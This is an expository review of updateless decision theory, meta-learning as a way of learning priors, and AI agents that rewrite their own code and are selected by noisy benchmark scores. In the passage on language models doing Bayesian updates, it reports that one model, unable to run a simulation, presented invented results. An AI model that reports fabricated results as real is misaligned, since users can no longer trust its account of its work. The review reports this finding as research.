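An agent that replaces its credences normally acts on the new ones. Wei Dai proposed an alternative, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009. However much a UDT agent learns, it acts on the policy, or complete plan of responses, that is best according to its prior.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced the case that people most often use to motivate the theory. In Demski and colleagues' version, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so. The agent knows all this when the coin lands heads and Omega asks for the money.

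An agent that conditionalizes is now certain of heads, so it refuses. Yet before the toss, it would have valued a policy of paying at 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45 and a policy of refusing at $0. If it had known about the game in advance, it would have wanted to bind itself to pay, perhaps with a contract that would cost it more than $10 if it refused. A UDT agent pays without a contract.

In this case, an agent that conditionalizes has a reason to change how it makes decisions, even though its belief about the coin is correct. Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility doesn't apply here, because what the agent gets on tails depends on what it would do after seeing heads.

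UDT's advice depends on the whole prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being that rewards people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting this being, which would pay a refuser $100, and 1 − p to meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then the better policy only if 45(1 − p) > 100p, so p must be below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. The same threshold applies even if the agent can see that it has met Omega.

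### When an updateless agent uses its evidence

A UDT agent often acts exactly as if it had updated. Demski and colleagues show when this happens, using a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely under the prior. Omega lets the agent watch some sample flips before the one that counts. In one version of the game, if that flip lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid after seeing the same sample. If the sample puts the chance of heads at h, the expected value of paying is 100(1 − h) − 10h, so the agent should pay when h is below 10/11. After 100 heads in a row, h is 101/102, so the agent should refuse.

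In the other version, Omega ignores the actual sample. On tails, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying across all the samples it might have seen. The agent should now pay whatever it sees, even after 100 heads. Under its prior, such a sample had a 1 in 101 chance, so being willing to pay in that case adds 1/101 to the agent's chance of the reward on tails. This is worth 1/2 × 1/101 × $100, or about 50 cents. The agent has to pay only if the next flip is heads too, and the prior probability of 101 heads in a row is 1/102, so the expected payment is about 10 cents.

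In general, a UDT agent acts on its evidence when its choice in one situation has almost no effect on how likely other situations are or how well it does in them. Most decisions are like this. The agent with the umbrella would make the same choices after each forecast under UDT as under conditionalization, because what it does on rainy days doesn't affect what happens on dry ones.

### Why an updateless agent leaves itself alone

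An agent that conditionalizes may want to rewrite itself before meeting Omega. Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a UDT agent never wants to rewrite itself, which means that UDT tiles. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise in their proof because their agents reason with probabilities.

The simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. For any policy π, let eff(π) be the policy that looks the same from outside but never self-modifies. If π would have a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, eff(π) has it only pretend to, then act as the rewired robot would have. The theorem needs one assumption, called fairness, which is that two policies with the same eff(π) have the same expected utility. A fair environment may penalise an agent for walking east, but not for being written in a particular programming language.

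To prove this, let m be any policy that includes self-modification. The policy eff(m) includes none, so applying eff again changes nothing, and eff(eff(m)) = eff(m). By fairness, m and eff(m) then have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative that leaves the agent unchanged, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. An agent that chose all its responses in one calculation has no later decisions left to trust, and no real agent could do the calculation. They turn to Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, which still uses the prior but works out each response only when it is needed.

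UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second try, and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self has a probability q of pressing green, then green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is below 1/3. Such an agent would gain by turning itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. The second theorem rules out these cases by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions is also at least as good when considered separately. Given this assumption and fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this is close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good, so it does little to explain why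 the agent should trust them.

In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule. The theorem allows only modifications that fix a single response and don't lead to further modifications. Suppose the agent considers changing itself so that it will do b in some other situation.

1. By a version of fairness, this is worth the same as pretending to make the change, given that the agent will do b anyway.
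2. That is worth no more than the best ordinary action now combined with the best response in the other situation.
3. The agent expects its own rule to find a response that good.
4. It knows that it will follow the rule, so it can already count on such a response without changing itself.

The agent only needs to know how it will decide in the other situation, not what it will do. But step 3 makes two strong assumptions: that the agent again has no coordination problems, and that it values its future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They add that the agent needs credences about its own credences, and that the known ways of handling these without contradiction are not computable in practice.

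They expect future theorems can allow larger modifications, though some limit will probably remain for agents that learn. A permanent change affects infinitely many future responses, either directly or through an endless chain of further changes. At any finite time, the agent has seen the results of only finitely many of them, so it can't learn from experience whether the change was good. It can test a new procedure for a year and learn how well it worked that year. If it then gives up the ability to switch back, it has to rely on its prior to predict how the procedure will work in all later years.

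Each theorem also uses one fixed prior to evaluate every option. The theorems show that an agent that accepts its prior has no reason to abandon it, much as an immodest inductive method does at least as well as any other by its own estimates. This is reassuring if the prior is good.

### A prior from before the agent could think

The agent facing Omega knows that the coin landed heads but still thinks 50 per cent was the right probability before the toss, so it has not rejected its prior. An agent that has come to think its prior was wrong from the start has a much weaker reason to act on it.

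Every agent with limited computing power is in this position about mathematics, because its initial credences, like a logical inductor's, can be almost anything. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 1/2 that 7 × 8 is 56 and 1/2 that it is 54. Omega asks it for $10, explaining that if 7 × 8 had been 54, Omega would have given $100 to an agent that pays when the answer is 56. Under the agent's initial credences, paying has an expected value of $45. An agent bound by those credences would keep accepting such offers long after it had learned to multiply. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Cole Wyeth objects that such an agent could follow a bad strategy forever because of one early mathematical mistake. He adds that UDT's supporters disagree about how far back the binding prior should go. On the most demanding view, the prior dates from before the agent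 existed, when the agent could have known nothing about the universe.

Wyeth instead proposes an agent that uses everything it knows now to choose a policy for the future. It would pay Omega if it had anticipated the game. He concedes that if such an agent could modify itself without restriction from the moment it starts running, it might bind itself while it still knew almost nothing.

Demski and colleagues accept that the early beliefs of a bounded agent are "terrible". They want the agent to treat the results of its own thinking like the sample flips, and act on them unless it has a good reason not to. To apply UDT this way, they treat the agent's new beliefs as what it observes when it thinks, so a policy becomes a function from complete lists of credences to actions. But on any given day, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that lists all of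 those prices is longer than any sentence it has priced. The inductor therefore has no meaningful credences about what its beliefs might become, and UDT needs those credences to compare policies.

Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction, an unpublished proposal that they describe, is meant to repair this. It starts with an inductor that already obeys the basic laws of probability and keeps its prices for short sentences, apart from rounding. It then assigns credences to the long sentences that describe possible future price lists. These credences must meet two main conditions. If the agent supposes that tomorrow's list will be Q, its credence in any sentence must equal that sentence's price in Q. Today's prices must also be the probability-weighted average of tomorrow's possible prices, as under Reflection. For example, if a sentence costs 60 cents today and will cost either 80 or 50 cents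 tomorrow, the agent must give the 80-cent list a probability of 1/3 and the 50-cent list 2/3. If the 80-cent list arrives, the agent conditionalizes on it to get its new credence.

Each day's thinking then counts as an ordinary Bayesian observation. But an agent could satisfy the conditions by being certain that its prices will never change, and it would then have given probability zero to every change that occurs. Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions. For example, an agent confident in a general law should be equally confident in each of its instances, however long the sentence stating that instance. They conjecture that some such set of conditions will support a better tiling theorem, but they haven't proved one. Even if they do, the proposal lets the agent plan for better beliefs but doesn't improve the beliefs it starts with.

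### Asking what one should have committed to

An agent may also have bound itself before it thought of some important possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that advanced AI systems might do this, because the first side to commit in a conflict often has the advantage. They use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first, but it predicts her perfectly and chooses its best response to what she will do. It swerves if she would dare whatever it did, and dares if she would swerve on seeing it dare.

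Alice may also be facing a "crazy" predictor, which dares whatever she does. Her utilities are:

| Alice's response if the predictor dares | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 (it swerves) | −10 (they crash) |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 |

If she gives the crazy predictor a prior probability of c, a policy of daring is worth −10c and a policy of swerving is worth −1, so she should commit to swerving if c is above 1/10.

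Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to daring because she expects the predictor to swerve, but then sees it dare. She then realizes for the first time that it might be crazy. A "closed-minded" updateless agent ignores the new idea and keeps to its plan, so if the predictor is crazy, they crash. An open-minded one adopts the prior it now thinks it should have started with, which includes the new possibility, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. If Alice decides that c should have been 1/2, she compares −5 for daring with −1 for swerving, and swerves.

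The open-minded agent is still updateless. Suppose Alice decides that c should have been 1/20. Daring was then the right policy, with a value of −0.5. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so she can infer that she is facing a crazy one, but she still dares and crashes. She revises her prior because she had left something out, as the agent watching the alternating coin did when it went back to its ur-prior. She doesn't let the predictor's move itself change her policy.

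This openness can let others exploit Alice. If thinking of crazy predictors would lead her to give c more than 1/10, a normal predictor can dare in order to give her the idea. She then swerves and gets −1, when a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider a compromise in which an agent is open-minded except where that would let others exploit it. In this game, the compromise has Alice dare even when she thinks swerving was the better policy all along, so they prefer to accept some exploitation. They also list conditions under which an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded. One is that other agents respond differently to the two kinds, perhaps because a closed-minded agent is easier to predict and so makes more convincing threats. The fairness assumption in the tiling theorems excludes environments where this happens.

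Their method requires a way to choose the new prior, which they leave open. They mention reverse Bayesianism and the objections to it. They would also like the agent to be able to revise its prior when it discovers a better principle for setting priors, even if it has thought of no new possibility.

### Worlds the agent knows it isn't in

Demski has argued that updateless agents need to be open-minded even about possibilities that were already in their prior. Suppose an agent's prior is split equally between Earth and Lizard World, where lizards richly reward any agent whose policy is to act on updated beliefs. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks for $10. A policy of paying has an expected value of $45 on Earth, which the prior weights by half. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $45, the agent refuses to pay, even though it knows it isn't in Lizard World. Giving Lizard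 World a lower prior probability only raises the reward needed, so at 1 per cent the agent still refuses if the reward is above $4,455.

An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior will include many stories like the one about the lizards. One reply is that any Bayesian can have a strange prior. For example, an agent might give up apples for life because it expects a god to reward it after death. Demski answers that UDT makes the problem worse, because an agent that updates can dismiss the lizards once it sees that it is on Earth. Another reply is that for every lizard that rewards a policy, some other imaginary creature might punish it. Demski doubts that all these rewards and punishments would cancel out. But he has withdrawn his claim that a broad prior would probably stop a UDT agent from learning, and now expects trouble in many situations unless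 someone designs the prior to prevent it.

As one remedy, Demski considers letting the binding prior move forward. The agent would always apply UDT using the credences it had at some earlier time, and that earlier time would also advance without limit, though perhaps far behind the present. Such an agent pays Omega over a recent coin toss, but if Omega returns every week to ask for more money because of the same toss, the agent eventually stops paying. A defender of UDT can object that an agent that updates at all has a reason to modify itself to stop updating. Demski replies that this reason is only as good as the prior behind it, and that designers unsure which of two priors was right would want their AI to find out and act on the answer.

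*Geometric UDT*, a later post by Demski, offers a more definite rule. Its example is about values, but Demski believes the same reasoning applies to an agent unsure which prior is correct. An AI knows that humans value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and can find out which within three seconds. Filling the world with rainbows has a utility of 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies has a utility of 90 if they value puppies. The calculation changes if utility under each hypothesis also depends on what the AI would have done in the other world. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". The table gives expected utilities under the prior.

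| Policy | Each hypothesis cares only about its own world | Each cares equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Find out, then make what humans value | 95 | 95 |

UDT recommends learning in the first column, but in the second it recommends making rainbows even after the AI has discovered that humans value puppies. Demski proposes bargaining between the hypotheses instead. The starting point is the policy of an agent that updates. Each alternative policy is scored by how much better it is than the starting point according to each hypothesis, and the AI chooses the policy with the highest product of these gains. The chosen policy then can't be worse than simply updating, according to any hypothesis. Here, any policy that is better than the starting point according to one hypothesis is worse according to the other, so the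 AI can go on making what humans value.

A commenter objects that if it makes no difference under either hypothesis which world is real, the AI should just make rainbows, since they take fewer resources. Demski answers that the humans have definite values, even if nobody knows them yet, and that making rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe if those values favour puppies. He also points out a flaw in the rule. If two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, any gain under one is a loss under the other, so the product can never be above zero. The AI then has no reason to make changes that would be improvements under all the other hypotheses.

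### Which updates are safe?

Martín Soto doubts that any general rule can tell an agent when to let new information affect its actions. In a reply to Soto's 2024 post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it reacts to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says the past self still had to decide how much the agent's later actions should depend on what it learned. More dependence lets an agent respond better to its circumstances but gives others more ways to exploit it, as Alice's case shows. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on the agent's prior, so agents with different priors will bind themselves differently and may end up in conflict.

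Demski answers this kind of objection by saying that an agent can update in some cases and not in others. Suppose an agent has $500 and Omega will ask it for $100 up to five times, all because of one coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for each of these payments. An agent that maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches pays twice. Paying k times gives a product of (500 − 100k) × (500 + 10,000k), which is 6.15 million for two payments and 6.1 million for three. Soto replies that each single decision still forces the same choice, and that studying which updates are dangerous in the actual world would teach us more than looking for a universal rule.

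Vanessa Kosoy proposes that an agent stay bound by its prior about the physical world but learn freely about mathematics. It would pay Omega if the offer depended on a coin toss, but not if it depended on 7 × 8. A commenter on Soto's post defends a similar division, arguing that it never discourages an agent from thinking clearly and that offers based on mathematical facts are probably rare. The commenter adds that an agent that expects such an offer can bind itself by some other means. Soto replies that the agent would have to do so before it had thought much, so it might bind itself badly. He also doubts that the line between the two kinds of information is sharp, and expects some agents to exploit those that learn freely about logic. The commenter answers that the line is clear enough for an agent that has a prior over universes, a channel for observations, and its own calculations.

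Kosoy's division would free a bounded agent from its arbitrary first opinions about mathematics, where the case for staying bound is weakest. But an agent that stayed updateless about physics would still take Lizard World into account, no matter how clearly it could see that it was on Earth, because Lizard World is a claim about the physical world.

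## What does meta-learning show about when to change a learning procedure?

An agent that conditionalizes and an agent that is updateless both depend on the prior they start with. Engineers seldom write down a prior for a learning system. Many instead use meta-learning, which trains the system on a large number of tasks so that it picks up a way of learning that suits those tasks. Meta-learning uses two loops. In the inner loop, the system adapts to one task by changing its beliefs, for example about how a new coin behaves after seeing a few flips. In the outer loop, a training process measures how well the system did on many tasks and changes the inference procedure it uses to adapt.

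### How training can produce a Bayesian

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain what this training leads to when the system is a neural network with a memory. The network reads a sequence one item at a time, updates its memory, and gives a probability for the next item. To train it on coins, an engineer repeats four steps:

1. Clear the network's memory.
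2. Pick a coin with a random bias, without giving the network the bias.
3. Flip the coin several times. The network predicts each flip in advance and gets a log score for it.
4. Adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it updates its memory and makes predictions, to improve the score.

After training, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes.

Suppose the network is trained on coins whose biases are all equally likely. Of the training sequences that begin with 8 heads in 10 flips, three quarters continue with another head. Nothing in the first ten flips shows which ones will, so the network gets the best average log score by giving heads a probability of 0.75. A Bayesian who starts by treating all biases as equally likely gives the same answer, (8 + 1)/(10 + 2). The same reasoning applies to any run of flips, so the best possible network predicts like a Bayesian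 whose prior is the distribution of training tasks, though nobody programmed it to conditionalize.

Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on 100,000 sequences of ten coin flips, and its memory came to track the numbers of heads and tails much as the ideal predictor would. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) found the same kind of match on a range of prediction and gambling tasks.

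The result assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it. In experiments with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) found that the gap between the network's predictions and the ideal predictor's generally shrank with more training examples and longer sequences. Ortega and colleagues also assume that later tasks resemble the training tasks.

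### A correct update from the wrong prior

Suppose the network is now given coins whose biases follow a Beta(20, 20) distribution, so that about 19 coins in 20 have a bias between 0.35 and 0.65. After 8 heads in 10 flips, the right probability for another head is (20 + 8)/(40 + 10) = 0.56, but the network still gives 0.75. The last column of the table is for a third supply of coins, half of which land heads 20 per cent of the time and half 80 per cent.

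| Heads in 10 flips | Network trained on all biases | Right answer for coins near fair | Right answer for the 20/80 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The network has conditionalized perfectly on a prior that is wrong for these coins. Its expected Brier score on the eleventh flip is on average about 0.024 worse than the best achievable. Because the coins are nearly fair, it would do better to ignore the flips and always answer 0.5, which would be only about 0.002 worse than the best.

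More flips of the same coin would eventually correct the network's estimate. If 560 of 1,000 flips land heads, the network gives 0.560 and the right answer is 0.558. But it starts each coin with an empty memory, so it makes the same mistake on the next coin, even after ten thousand coins. The evidence about how biases are distributed is spread over many coins, but the inner loop deals with one at a time. Someone who kept records across coins would soon notice the problem. Under the network's prior, every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so about 273 coins in 1,000 should give at least 8 heads in their first ten flips, but only about 76 in 1,000 of the new coins do.

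An outer loop uses this kind of evidence. If an engineer keeps training the network with the new coins, its answer after 8 heads will move towards 0.56. Calculated from the network's present credences, that move worsens its expected Brier score by 2 × 0.19², or about 0.07, so the accuracy argument for keeping a prior counts against it. The outer loop scores the network's predictions against real flips of many coins rather than against those credences, so it can correct a prior even when that prior has the best expected score by its own credences.

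### Which changes need new weights

An engineer can sometimes get the effect of a new prior without retraining. If the network receives 19 invented heads and 19 invented tails before the first real flip, then after 8 heads in 10 real flips it will answer (19 + 8 + 1)/(38 + 10 + 2) = 0.56. It will be right about near-fair coins as long as it receives the same invented flips before each new coin. The engineer still has to know how the new coins are distributed, but uses that knowledge to choose the input instead of retraining the network in the outer loop.

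No set of invented flips can make the network's answers correct for the 20/80 mixture. It would need equal numbers of invented heads and tails to be correct after 5 heads in 10. But equal numbers pull its answers towards one half, so its answer after 6 heads in 10 could never exceed 0.58, when the correct answer is 0.76.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, tested this limit on two kinds of network trained on coins of every bias. They searched for the best introduction of six items to put before the real flips, and also allowed "soft" items, which are strings of numbers that no flip could produce. With soft items, both networks predicted a single coin with a bias of 0.2 as well as possible. For the 20/80 mixture, no introduction was good enough, even with 25 items, but several ways of retraining the weights succeeded.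 Genewein and colleagues note that retraining would make a network worse at its original tasks, unless someone keeps a copy of the old weights. For instance, a network that expects coins near fair gives heads a probability of only 0.60 after ten heads in a row, which is a poor prediction if the coin has two heads.

The right evidence could thus have produced some changes of prior, and an agent can imitate those changes by conditioning on invented data. The other changes require a different procedure.

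### Priors made of synthetic tables

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to tables of data, such as a bank's records of past borrowers, in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They trained their model, TabPFN, on about 130 million artificial tables, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026). A program generated these from randomly chosen networks of causes and effects, with noise and other irregularities common in real tables. A user gives TabPFN a table with some answers missing, and it predicts them in a single pass without changing its weights.

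The program that generates the tables is the prior. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) explains that the exact Bayesian calculation is intractable for any realistic prior of this kind. Training replaces the calculation with a network that approximates its result. Designers can therefore use a prior even if they can only sample from it, and to change the prior, they rewrite the program and train again.

The network works better the more closely a real table resembles the artificial ones. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a systematic mismatch can make the network's predictions less accurate and its probabilities less well calibrated. This is again the problem of a misspecified model. The review compares methods on real credit data to test whether the artificial tables prepare a network for loan data.

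### Learning rules that a machine discovered

In the coin and table examples, the outer loop changes a prior, but it can also change the rule by which a system learns from experience. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, this rule determines how the system's weights change after it tries something. People have usually designed such rules by hand. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead used a neural network as the rule. They had many agents learn to play games with it, and adjusted it so that the agents learned to play better.

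The first version, Disco57, outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on Atari video games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that it also worked on the ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack games, which were not used to discover it. A second version, Disco103, was discovered using a more varied set of 103 games and did better. The rule includes predictions whose meaning nobody specified. Google DeepMind's *disco rl* says these identify upcoming events such as large rewards.

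Nobody proved that the rule was good before using it, which a Gödel machine would have had to do. The evidence for the rule is its results, especially on new games, because a rule that has only been fitted to the training games might exploit their peculiarities. *GREMLIN* (2026) went further and discovered a rule without any human-designed games. Its training environments were sixteen neural networks with random rules and rewards. The resulting rule beat its untrained version on all 26 test games, but it is still unclear whether longer training would make it competitive with the best rules.

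### Do language models update as Bayesians would?

Training on a vast mixture of texts does not guarantee that a language model will conditionalize on what it reads. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with a simulated traveller who chooses between three flights in each of five rounds. The model recommends a flight each round and can infer the traveller's tastes only from earlier choices. After the last round, an exact Bayesian calculation picks the right flight 81 per cent of the time. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, was right 37 per cent of the time, barely above chance, and did no better after five rounds than after one.

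Qiu and colleagues then trained one copy of the model to give the correct answers and another to imitate the Bayesian calculation's guesses, including the wrong ones. Both copies trained only on the flight task, but the table also gives their accuracy on two other tasks.

| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
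| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |

The gains on hotels and shopping suggest that training changed how the model learns about a person, and didn't just teach it about flights. Training on the guesses probably worked better because they show what someone could reasonably conclude from the evidence so far, whereas the correct answer in round one depends on tastes that no one could know yet. Ortega and colleagues' argument implies that enough training on correct answers should also lead to Bayesian prediction, so the result in the second row may be due to limited training.

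Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, estimated these models' beliefs about the traveller from the activity in their middle layers. The copy trained on guesses made the Bayesian choice 84 per cent of the time, and the copy trained on answers 69 per cent. The first copy's beliefs were also closer to the Bayesian ones. Transplanting them into the second copy improved its choices, but not to the level of the first. Training had therefore changed both the beliefs and how the model used them.

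When real people replaced the simulated travellers, the trained models did better than the exact calculation they had imitated. The calculation assumed that people always choose according to their stated tastes, but many didn't. A procedure that follows Bayes' rule exactly can therefore do worse than an approximate one if its model of the world is wrong.

Newer models need less help. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a prior over eight invented classes of protein, along with the probabilities of every experimental result, and asked them to update after each of six experiments. Models did badly when they had to answer immediately, but Gemma 4 31B matched the exact calculation throughout when it could reason first. In a harder version, the calculation had no exact solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this and decided to run a simulation, but it couldn't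 run one and reported invented results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct answer. It had switched algorithms while its weights stayed fixed, so a model can make some changes to its procedure within the inner loop. But Filbry and colleagues supplied the correct prior, so a model could do perfectly on their test without being able to notice a bad prior.

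The same models were much less coherent across separate conversations than within one. When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate conversations, they could usually construct a Dutch book from the answers in more than half of the cases. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Like the coin network, a model that starts each conversation afresh has nothing to keep its answers consistent with. However, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates became less Bayesian as an interaction went on.

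### Weights that change during use

Some systems keep changing their weights after training, a technique called test-time training. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), a model's "fast" weights change as it reads a text and return to their starting values before the next one, while its "slow" weights stay fixed. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) uses such changes as a long-term memory of what the model has read, and its outer loop learns the starting values that make the changes most useful.

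These systems can change their fast weights without revising their inference procedures. The coin network could store its counts of heads and tails in fast weights instead of a separate memory, and it would still answer 0.75 after 8 heads in 10. The procedure changes if something alters how the fast weights respond to evidence, and in these systems only the outer loop does that, during training.

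The two loops can also have different objectives. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026), a model writes out reasoning about a problem, trains briefly on what it has written, and then answers with its new weights. The inner loop makes the model more likely to produce that reasoning, correct or not, while the outer loop scores the final answers. If the model repeatedly made the same mistake on a new kind of problem, the inner loop could entrench it. Only further outer training on such problems would teach the model to adapt differently.

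### Who runs the outer loop

In all these cases, people chose the training tasks and what counted as success, and the system that changed didn't have to judge that its old procedure was faulty. The outer loop has its own procedure, including a way of making changes and a rule for how large they should be. Engineers can improve this procedure too. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of running the outer loop, such as simulated evolution and having language models propose new code. Some further process has to compare the results, so there is always an outermost loop that nothing in the system revises, as with a mixture of predictors.

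An agent could run a simple outer loop for itself. If the coin network were paired with a program that recorded the number of heads from every coin, the program could estimate the distribution of biases and retrain the network to match it. The program should keep the new weights only if they do better than the old ones on coins it had set aside.

Coins set aside in this way come from the same supply, so they can't show how the new procedure would do with coins from a different supply. Discovered learning rules have a larger version of this problem. The agents that produced Disco103 learned alone, in games whose rules didn't change. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines what happens when an agent using the rule has a teammate who is also learning. The teammate's behaviour then changes in response to the agent's, which single-player games don't test.

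## How do AI agents that edit their own code decide which changes to keep?

In meta-learning, engineers run the outer loop that changes how a system learns. Some AI agents now do part of this work themselves by rewriting their own code. The original Gödel machine could rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so their system tests each change instead.

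### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Each agent in the system is a language model with a program around it. The program gives the model its instructions and tools, and determines how it goes about a task. An agent can edit the program but not the model. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of working agents. The choice is random but favours agents with high scores and few working children.
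2. Show a language model the log of a task the parent failed, and have it propose one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make the improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the resulting child on 10 programming tasks, and on up to 190 more if it does well.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The rule in step 5 keeps a child in the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later change may build on it. The best agent in the main run had two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

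That run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and tested agents on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source projects. The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried versions of the system with a part removed or simplified.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
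|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the top scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Both the archive and the agents' growing skill at editing seem to matter, but the comparison doesn't control for spending. The full system's SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each version in the last two rows cost about $10,000.

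The best agents had changed their algorithms to edit single passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose among them. The model's weights stayed fixed, as did the archive, the tests, the rule for picking parents and the method of turning failures into proposals. Most of such an agent's inference procedure is in the weights, so the system revised only a small part of it. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that one unchanging program with access to the same model and tests could simulate the whole process, including the edits.

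### Finding better changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that scores well will also be good at producing better agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this on 60 SWE-bench tasks. The correlation between the Darwin system's scores for agents and the best result among their descendants was only 0.29, where 1 would be perfect. Their own system rates an agent by the combined share of tasks that it and all its descendants have solved. Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solved 12 and 18, while agent B solved 24 and its children solved 30 and 36. A has the better score, but B gets the higher rating because its family solved 90 of 180 tasks and A's solved 60. This estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with later results.

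The Huxley-Gödel Machine also changes how it chooses the final agent. It estimates a range for each agent's true success rate and ranks agents by the same point in each range. If that point is near the bottom, an agent that solved 80 of 100 tasks ranks above one that solved 9 of 10. With the same number of tests, the system solved 34 of the 60 tasks (56.7 per cent) and the Darwin system solved 32 (53.3 per cent). The newer system also needed less than half the processor time.

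In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the step that turns failures into proposed changes, which the Darwin system had fixed and tailored to coding. When the task was to predict which research papers a conference had accepted, the score on unseen papers rose from 0 to 0.71. The rise was this large partly because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format. The Darwin system scored 0.59 after people rewrote its fixed step for this task, and the difference was not statistically significant. The result was stronger when the improved editing procedures were applied to a new task, grading mathematical solutions. In 50 attempts, they produced substantial gains, while the original procedure typically produced none. The agents had therefore become better at improving agents, not only at their original tasks.

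Testing changes only helps if the agent proposes the right one. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) planted rules, some of which caused errors, in agents' instructions and had each agent revise itself after seeing a failure. The revision neutralised a rule in 44 per cent of cases when the failure was of the kind the rule concerned, and in 16 per cent otherwise. But the agents never stated in their diagnoses that a rule was wrong. When a rule about rounding caused failures, they mostly blamed its use where it wasn't needed, and they narrowed the rule.

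### How much of a gain is luck?

All these systems choose winners by noisy scores. To tell a success rate of p₁ from one of p₂, an agent has to test each version on about this many tasks:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing success rates of 53 and 50 per cent takes about 4,400 tasks for each version, if the test limits false alarms to 5 per cent (z = 1.96) and has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (z = 0.84). The Darwin system used at most 200.

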